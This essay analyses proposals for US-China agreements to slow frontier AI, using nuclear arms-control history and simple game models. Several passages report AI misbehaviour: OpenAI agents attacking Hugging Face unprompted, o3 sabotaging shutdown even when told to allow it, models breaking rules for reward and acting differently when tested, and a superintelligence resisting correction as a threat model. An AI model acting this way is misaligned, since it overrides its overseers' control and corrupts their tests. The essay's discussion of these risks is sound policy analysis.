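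In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi. Zvi stresses that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. People who accept that request still disagree about whether the tools should include a treaty with China.

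### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the full text of a treaty to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the delay might have to last decades. Their reasoning is roughly this:

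1. A superintelligence whose aims differ from ours could permanently disempower humanity, and nobody knows how to give it the right aims.
2. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months.
3. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.
4. A halt therefore has to cover the whole world, and the United States and China together have enough influence to bring almost every other country into it.

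Scher and colleagues think companies are on course to fail at the first problem. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even readers who put the chance at only 10 per cent should find it unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

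An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Other powerful countries could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A small council would give negotiators the advantage Waltz saw in having only two great powers.

The main limits apply to training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to produce a model:

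| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

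Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A small group could therefore cheat a little without being noticed, but it would struggle to complete a prohibited run before its chips became obsolete.

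The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. A researcher could break the agreement by pursuing a new idea with a modest number of chips, so Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The research restrictions go further than those in the main Cold War treaties. The ABM Treaty, for example, let research on missile defence continue.

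Countries that refused to join would face sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports. If they still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt their projects. This resembles how the superpowers enforced the Non-Proliferation Treaty against weaker states. Such threats would be much less useful against the United States or China, and under this agreement the two leading powers would also have to give up something they are both racing to build. Each would have to comply out of a belief that cheating might kill its own people too.

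Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, inspections might expose secrets, and authoritarian governments might gain some new opportunities. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. They wrote the treaty so that governments would have a text ready if a disaster or a change of opinion suddenly made them want one, and they include a plan for adopting it in stages.

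### A speed limit on self-improvement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are capable enough to study, and he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

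Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he worries that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months if models become more capable without better safeguards.

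His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as Anthropic has committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

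Amodei divides the last step into four levels, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describe:

1. a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons;
2. tests of powerful models before release, for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control;
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, for which he takes the SALT agreements as a model;
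4. a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

The first level would add little to what the two governments have already promised as members of the Biological Weapons Convention. The third would be much deeper, because it would restrain something their leading companies are trying hard to do. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missile launchers SALT limited, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside. A speed limit that measured the wrong thing would also probably lead companies to seek progress elsewhere, much as SALT I's launcher limits left the superpowers free to add warheads.

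Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead. He supports tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that reach China, and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a large lead would give the democracies "breathing room" to slow down. According to The Indian Express, he thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could make later negotiations easier.

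The history of SALT only partly supports this plan. The Soviet Union rejected the 1964 freeze while it was behind in missiles, but it readily accepted equal limits on missile defence, where American officials expected to pull ahead. A lead may therefore persuade the weaker side to negotiate, but probably only if the stronger side offers equal terms.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. On this view, restrictions are most valuable as something Washington can offer to give up. Amodei would keep the chip controls during negotiations, so it is less clear what he would offer Beijing beyond a lower risk of disaster.

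The New Indian Express makes a related criticism, using a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper thinks Amodei hopes to prevent this by withholding chips. But in the model, Subversion ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If the model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more for a treaty than export controls would.

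Others think the United States could slow down without waiting for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding just behind the leader, because they learn from American models and reuse methods American companies have already tested. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might slow down too. This argument makes a treaty less urgent, but it does not show what would happen once a Chinese company took the lead.

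Amodei runs a company that sells frontier AI, and it was preparing to list on the stock market when he published the essay. Some critics suspect he wants rules that would protect established companies from competition. But some of his largest competitors supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Each may want to slow down only if the others do, which is a good reason, both commercially and for safety, to ask for a common rule.

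In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes American legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed such a law, American negotiators could ask China to match a limit that American companies already had to obey. However, China would not be obliged to match it without a treaty.

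### Agreements that stop short of a treaty

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with "real teeth" are probably not possible at present. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer to avoid a disaster, whatever the other did. The two countries would meet to warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous abilities in a model, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control.

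Some of these methods might also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, but would discuss techniques only in general terms where the trade-off seemed worse. He thinks both countries have something to teach, since the United States has done more technical research on frontier safety and China has four years of experience with detailed AI rules, including compulsory registration and testing of models.

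Sheehan expects American and Chinese experts to learn whether the other side understands a danger well enough to act on it in its own interest, but he does not expect the two governments to trust each other's promises. If Chinese officials claimed to be testing for a particular risk, American specialists could usually tell from a detailed conversation whether they had thought about it seriously. This could make each side less tempted to assume the worst. It may be enough in a Stag Hunt, where both sides prefer mutual restraint. It would help much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a country that fully understands the danger may still want to get ahead.

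Sheehan also insists that the United States should not relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. That worry is reasonable for research, where half-hearted work is of little use, but less convincing for a limit on computing power, which a government can obey without enthusiasm. Arms control has often depended on such trades. Sheehan calls binding agreements a "bonus" and accepts that his approach may prove insufficient.

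Robert Trager, who helps run an AI governance programme at Oxford, argues in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) that there is little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but that governments could set up an international standards body within months. His main model for this body is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and about 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards.

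The task force judges whether a country's laws and regulators meet its standards, without sending inspectors into banks. It puts countries that fall short on grey or black lists, and members must then examine transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. Banks fear large fines and losing access to dollars, so many stop doing business in those countries.

An AI body could work in a similar way. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require independent safety assessments, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Anyone could read a country's laws to check whether it had adopted the rules. Members could refuse to buy AI products from countries that failed this check, or to sell them chips, cloud computing and advanced models. The Netherlands might withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips,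 and South Korea might withhold memory. The body could collect data from the firms that supply AI companies with computing power to learn whether those companies were obeying the rules.

Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The Financial Action Task Force is an encouraging precedent for how fast such a body can grow, but less so for whether it can discipline a great power. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had asked it to. Disciplining the United States or China would be harder for an AI body, since many of its members would depend on American or Chinese AI. The body might work very well at stopping reckless companies from moving to countries with weak rules but do little to restrain the United States and China, the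 two countries that matter most.

An even more modest proposal, in a column in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, recommends three conditions for the most powerful systems: somebody is clearly responsible for any harm, outside evaluators can check the developer's claims, and somebody has the authority and technical means to shut the system down. The United States, China and the European Union would adopt these conditions by the early 2030s. Nobody would have to slow down, so the leader would lose little by agreeing. But the conditions do not settle when a system should be shut down, and a government in a close race might choose not to do it.

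### The case against AI arms control

Dodge, who accused democracies of overlooking treaty violations, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, apply Gray's argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that the United States and China want incompatible international orders and that AI increases a country's power to shape the international order. As long as that is true, they argue, each country will undermine any rule that actually restrains it.

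Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why China calls for international rules on AI. The first is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everybody else slows down. The second is that it expects to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, whereas the Communist Party could decide that Chinese companies need not. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet conduct during the Cold War, and they accuse China of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations.

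AI is also unlike the weapons that earlier treaties limited. The same model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. Dodge and Hochberg therefore call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and cap. They would have the United States and its allies deny China the things it needs to compete, such as chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people. "Going as quickly as possible", they conclude, is the only plausible way to stay ahead. (They add that Claude largely wrote their section on the present state of AI, which contains this technical argument.)

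Unequal enforcement is the strongest part of the case. American companies have employees who can speak to journalists, shareholders who can sue and courts that can order them to produce documents. China has fewer ways for violations to become public against the government's wishes. The same limits could therefore constrain American companies more than Chinese ones, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how far an authoritarian government can exploit that advantage. However, the claim that the Soviet Union had an "extremely poor" compliance record is too sweeping, given the missiles it destroyed under the INF Treaty.

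Dodge and Hochberg are less consistent about chips. They argue that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, but their own policy requires the United States to know where advanced chips go and who uses them. They report that restricted chips have leaked through intermediaries and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to them through cloud services. This shows that tracking chips would be difficult under export controls as well as under a treaty, though a treaty could give inspectors some help from the Chinese government.

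Dodge and Hochberg's account of AI's dangers is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They describe an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI risk research group, told several models that they might be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow it. They take this as a reason to stop the technology from spreading. But if AI systems can act against the people who built them, the systems are a danger as well as China, and moving as fast as possible may increase that danger.

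Some opponents of a treaty still accept some agreements. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that agreements can help against some malicious uses of AI. He considers bans and pauses largely futile because countries will not give up abilities their adversaries are developing. He could therefore support the first level of Amodei's plan while opposing the third.

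### What the disagreement depends on

People who want a treaty usually think uncontrolled AI threatens both countries more than either country threatens the other. A simple calculation shows how much work this premise does. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 0 and winning the race at *W*. Let *p* be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe, with a loss of *L*. Winning is then better than mutual restraint if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pL*, or:

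***W*/*L* > *p*/(1 − *p*)**

If *p* is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is one-ninth, so a government would prefer to race if it thought the benefit of victory was more than a ninth of the harm from a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues have human extinction in mind, and very few benefits could be that large. An official who imagines a serious but limited accident may accept the same 10 per cent estimate and still want to race. At 50 per cent, the benefit of victory would have to exceed the harm from the catastrophe.

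Fear of catastrophe turns the race into something like a Stag Hunt, but it does not ensure cooperation. If China races anyway, American restraint does not remove the danger, because a Chinese system could also escape control. The United States might then prefer to race too, hoping to build the system more carefully. To cooperate, a government therefore needs to believe both that the danger is serious and that its rival will hold back. Dodge and Hochberg mainly deny that the rival will hold back. Scher and colleagues think verification can establish that it will, and Sheehan hopes that talks between experts will at least stop each side from assuming the worst.

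The positions also differ on timing. Scher and colleagues want to act early because chips will spread and new methods may make monitoring harder. Trager wants an institution within months that governments can strengthen later. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements but expects the American bargaining position to improve over several years. If AI progress is as fast as he thinks, waiting three to five years for that improvement could mean negotiating after the most dangerous systems exist.

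### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to keep humans in charge of some decisions, but they have not agreed on any limit on training or deploying frontier models.

| Date | What they agreed | Form | Legally binding | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each side's account of a summit | No | No |
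| May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Announced after a summit | No | No limit to monitor |
| September 2026 | To set up a channel for reporting AI incidents | Written, in a White House fact sheet | No | No limit to monitor |
| November 2026 | To keep humans in military decisions | Spoken, as reported by the US Treasury Secretary | No | No |

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible but required little of either side, since neither had announced a plan to let AI make that decision. It did not cover the many ways in which AI might influence a human decision, for example by analysing warnings of an attack.

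The Trump administration then put much more emphasis on winning. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States refused to. In July 2025 both governments published AI plans. The American plan was called *Winning the Race*. Premier Li Qiang presented the Chinese plan, which was for international cooperation, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way for Beijing to write the rules and spread technology to itself and its allies.

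Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to establish an official dialogue on AI. In September, during a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House announced steps towards an incident reporting hotline. Amodei welcomed these steps in his second essay. The closest precedent is the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which also didn't require either side to reduce its forces. The new hotline could be very useful if an AI system escaped control in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But it depends on each government choosing to report, and a government may not want to reveal that its most advanced system has failed.

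Trump publicly opposed slowing down the same month. Within three days of Amodei's first essay, he called fears about AI a "hoax", and he later said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. A government that believes this will find almost any binding limit too risky, because even a small chance of being cheated could put everything at risk.

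China calls for international rules, but the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An article in a party newspaper is weaker evidence of policy than a statement by Xi. Still, the complaint is understandable, because Amodei asks China to accept a slower pace while the United States restricts China's access to chips and tries to extend its lead.

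At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump also rejected the idea of global rules. Shortly afterwards, according to Il Giornale, he said he was open to "common guardrails" with China. Bessent reported that month that the two governments had reached an understanding on keeping humans in military decisions. This would go beyond the nuclear promise of 2024 if it covered all uses of force. But no written statement contains it, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which decisions it covers, and the governments could later disagree about what they had agreed.

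It is also unclear whether the promised dialogue has begun. Sheehan described it as still to come in late July. Il Giornale's column, published after the Shenzhen summit, refers to a dialogue already under way between Washington and Beijing but gives no meeting date or attendees.

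## Whether the contest over AI resembles the nuclear one

The Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. By then both superpowers also understood that neither could win a nuclear war. In AI, China is still behind, and many people in Washington think the contest can be won. On these two points, the AI contest looks more like the nuclear contest of the early 1960s than that of the 1970s. But a country that lost control of its own AI could be among the victims, a risk that had no counterpart at any stage of the nuclear contest.

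### Chips and models

Segal, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' programme on digital policy, calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, but the United States has far more compute than China. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

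China's share is smaller still if one counts only what its companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, when Google alone held about 25 per cent. That count leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

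American export controls explain much of the gap, but Washington has applied them unevenly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. More recently, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* repeats a report that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has delayed new models as a result. China cannot easily make up the shortage at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

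Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Newer estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that a Chinese model released in June 2026 was about as capable as an American one released six months earlier. It was about four months behind in cyber skills. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

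Single results can give a very different impression. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset overnight. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found the model significantly below the frontier in cyber skills. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index and the best American one scored 65, and says the lag could grow to nine months.

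Percentages can also make the gap between US and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index for a gap of only 2.7 per cent. When both countries' models score close to the maximum on a test, a few points can separate models built many months apart.

China's position in AI depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to make distillation harder. If they succeed, China could fall further behind even if its engineers work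 as well as before.

### What the leader and the follower would accept

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

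When the Soviet Union turned down the freeze of 1964, the United States had more than five times as many nuclear warheads. Yet Moscow had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty a year earlier, when it was just as far behind. That treaty let it keep testing underground and building missiles, so it could keep catching up. A country that is behind may therefore accept a limit before it catches up, as long as the limit does not make its disadvantage permanent.

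This makes the form of an AI limit very important. Three rules could each apply equally to both countries and still have quite different effects on the American lead:

| Rule for both countries | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| No new AI chips | The United States keeps about seven times as much compute |
| No model better than today's best American one | China draws level in about seven months, if it keeps up its present pace |
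| Progress at no more than half the present pace | The gap in capability stays the same but takes twice as long to cover |

The last row follows from Epoch AI's finding that the most capable models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag is worth about 8 points. If both countries could gain only 7 points a year, China would still be 8 points behind but would need 14 months to reach the present American level.

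Beijing thus has good reason to prefer a ceiling to the speed limit that Amodei proposes, while Washington prefers the speed limit. A ceiling would not make the two countries fully equal, because the United States has more chips and could run many more copies of equally good models. That advantage might make a ceiling easier for Washington to accept, and might lead Beijing to ask for looser chip controls in return.

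The American record as nuclear leader gives some idea of what Washington would offer on AI. The United States proposed nuclear limits in 1946 and 1964, when they would have preserved its lead, and accepted rough equality in missiles only after the Soviet Union had achieved it. The usual argument against any limit on AI is that the American lead is too short. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

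A longer lead would not necessarily change this. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing leads people to seize on any Chinese strength, whether or not it affects frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to turn that electricity into computing power. Even if the American lead in models doubled, people could still cite China's advantage in electricity.

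Companies that support slowing down can add to this pressure. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape its rules and norms. Under that goal, Washington has no obvious point at which to stop widening its lead.

ChinaTalk's partial answer is that slowing down shrinks the leader's advantage less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth a 13-month lead, and the lead depends on the logarithm of that advantage, then an eightfold advantage is worth about ten months. American companies could therefore give up half their compute and lose only a quarter of that lead. This rough estimate suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without falling behind.

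### A prize for the winner and a danger for both

Nuclear parity made a small lead in missiles less valuable, but a small lead in AI may be more valuable when rivals are close. Stafford and colleagues, in a mathematical model that Hatz describes, combine an arms race with a patent race, in which finishing slightly earlier can win the whole prize. They find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

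Some people expect the first country with superintelligence to gain an irreversible lead. It might locate every enemy submarine or build a missile shield without gaps, and so escape nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics of this view. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. For example, Soviet agents obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its very tight security.

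*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is a mistake even if the prize is real. The United States might lose. Racing might also cause a war, since AI is harder to count than missiles and each government could overestimate its own strength. A government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before the gap became permanent. Rendall and colleagues find such an attack hard to imagine between nuclear-armed states but don't rule it out, and they note that competition for advanced chips makes a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

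Their greatest worry is that everybody could lose control of the technology. Developers train an AI system by rewarding what it does, and they know much less about why it does it. A system could behave well in training while pursuing a goal that its makers never intended. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a superintelligence might resist correction even if it weren't hostile to humans. A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and rewards whoever skips it.

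An uncontrolled AI system would endanger the country that built it as well as others. This changes the incentive to cheat, and the repeated-game condition, δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), can show by how much. With the earlier values of 3 for restraint (*R*), 1 for an open race (*P*) and 0.9 for δ, and a cheating payoff (*T*) of 20, the agreement tolerated a detection lag (*n*) of only one period. That result assumed that cheating did not endanger the country that cheated.

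1. Suppose instead that cheating has a 60 per cent chance of bringing the prize and a 40 per cent chance of bringing a loss of 20. Its expected value is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4.
2. With *T* at 4, the right-hand side falls to 1/3. Since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ about 0.31, the agreement now survives a lag of ten periods.

Monitoring that would be hopelessly slow without the danger could be good enough with it. But the improvement comes late, as other values for the danger show:

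| Chance of catastrophe, as the government sees it | Expected value of cheating | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 period |
| 10% | 16 | 1 period |
| 20% | 12 | 1 period |
| 30% | 8 | 3 periods |
| 40% | 4 | 10 periods |
| 45% | 2 | Any |

A government that goes from seeing no risk of disaster to seeing a 20 per cent risk barely becomes a safer partner, while a rise from 30 to 40 per cent makes a large difference. The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss were 140 instead of 20, a 10 per cent chance of disaster would be enough to lower the expected value of cheating to 4.

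The open race after a broken agreement would also be dangerous. If that danger lowered *P* from 1 to −5, the tolerable lag in the 40 per cent case would double to 20 periods. The example also assumes that the players can absorb a catastrophe and keep playing, so it understates the worst outcomes.

All of this depends on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. If Washington thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent and Beijing thinks it is 10 per cent, Beijing is still tempted to cheat unless Washington can catch it within one period. Washington also has to know what Beijing believes, or it will plan for the worst. A government that trusts its own engineers may accept that AI is dangerous in general but think its own project is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

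Fear of the rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a substitute for nuclear parity, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If each country could sabotage any AI project through which the other sought to dominate it, neither could expect to achieve dominance. This would bring AI closer to the conditions of 1972 without requiring the two countries to have equally capable models. It works only if each side can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war, and experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could do that.

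### What the two governments seem to believe

The companies have produced the most direct evidence of danger. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR, an independent evaluator, published its own investigation. Rendall and colleagues cite both as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. They also cite OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model as part of the evidence that advanced systems can often tell when somebody is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they can. This behavior would make a developer's reassuring test results less convincing to its own government, and even less convincing to a foreign one.

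A company has little to gain from announcing that its AI agents attacked another company, so its account of such an incident deserves some trust. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown after a series of such incidents. It adds that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

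American officials have talked more about winning. Trump has called fears of AI a hoax and boasted that the United States is "leading China, and all others" and will stay ahead. His later openness to common guardrails suggests that he sees some danger, but it does not show that he thinks the danger comes close to outweighing the benefits of winning.

China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues argue that it does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes AI Plus, a government programme to bring AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools. If Beijing mainly wants AI for these purposes, it values winning less and would give up less by accepting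 a limit on the most powerful models.

A less comforting explanation is that China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it has little reason to announce a race it would probably lose. It might join one if it got more chips, and its armed forces have long wanted AI. The absence of a visible race is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do near parity, and no evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control. *Global Times* treated Amodei's warning as a trick to hold China back, which is how Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

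Hiroshima did not produce an arms control agreement. Everybody could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, but the Soviet Union still decided to build one because it feared an American monopoly. This weakens a common objection to the nuclear comparison, which Hatz notes, that AI has had no Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger. An American bomb did not threaten the United States in the way that an uncontrolled American AI might. A severe AI accident could therefore convince both governments that they share a danger, as Hiroshima did not, if they blamed the technology and not each other.

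Both countries can share safety knowledge before an accident happens. Rendall and colleagues point out that no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But a study by Ding, which Hatz summarises, finds that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information.

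### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many critics think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful. They say AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies control it, and it changes too fast for treaties. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows which policies would fail. Her reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to inferring that an AI agreement would last because START I did. For that inference, each difference matters to the extent that it changes what the two governments would gain from cheating or lose from restraint.

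The superpowers could order their own armies to dismantle missiles, but private companies own the leading AI models. The American government would have to restrain companies that spend far more on AI than it does. According to Segal, Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading companies also understand their models better than regulators do. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its model in operations in Iran.

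An American promise would therefore need a domestic law behind it. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party has firmer control over its companies, which would make it easier for China to keep a promise, but also easier to order companies to break it. Still, the small number of companies involved makes private ownership less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute.

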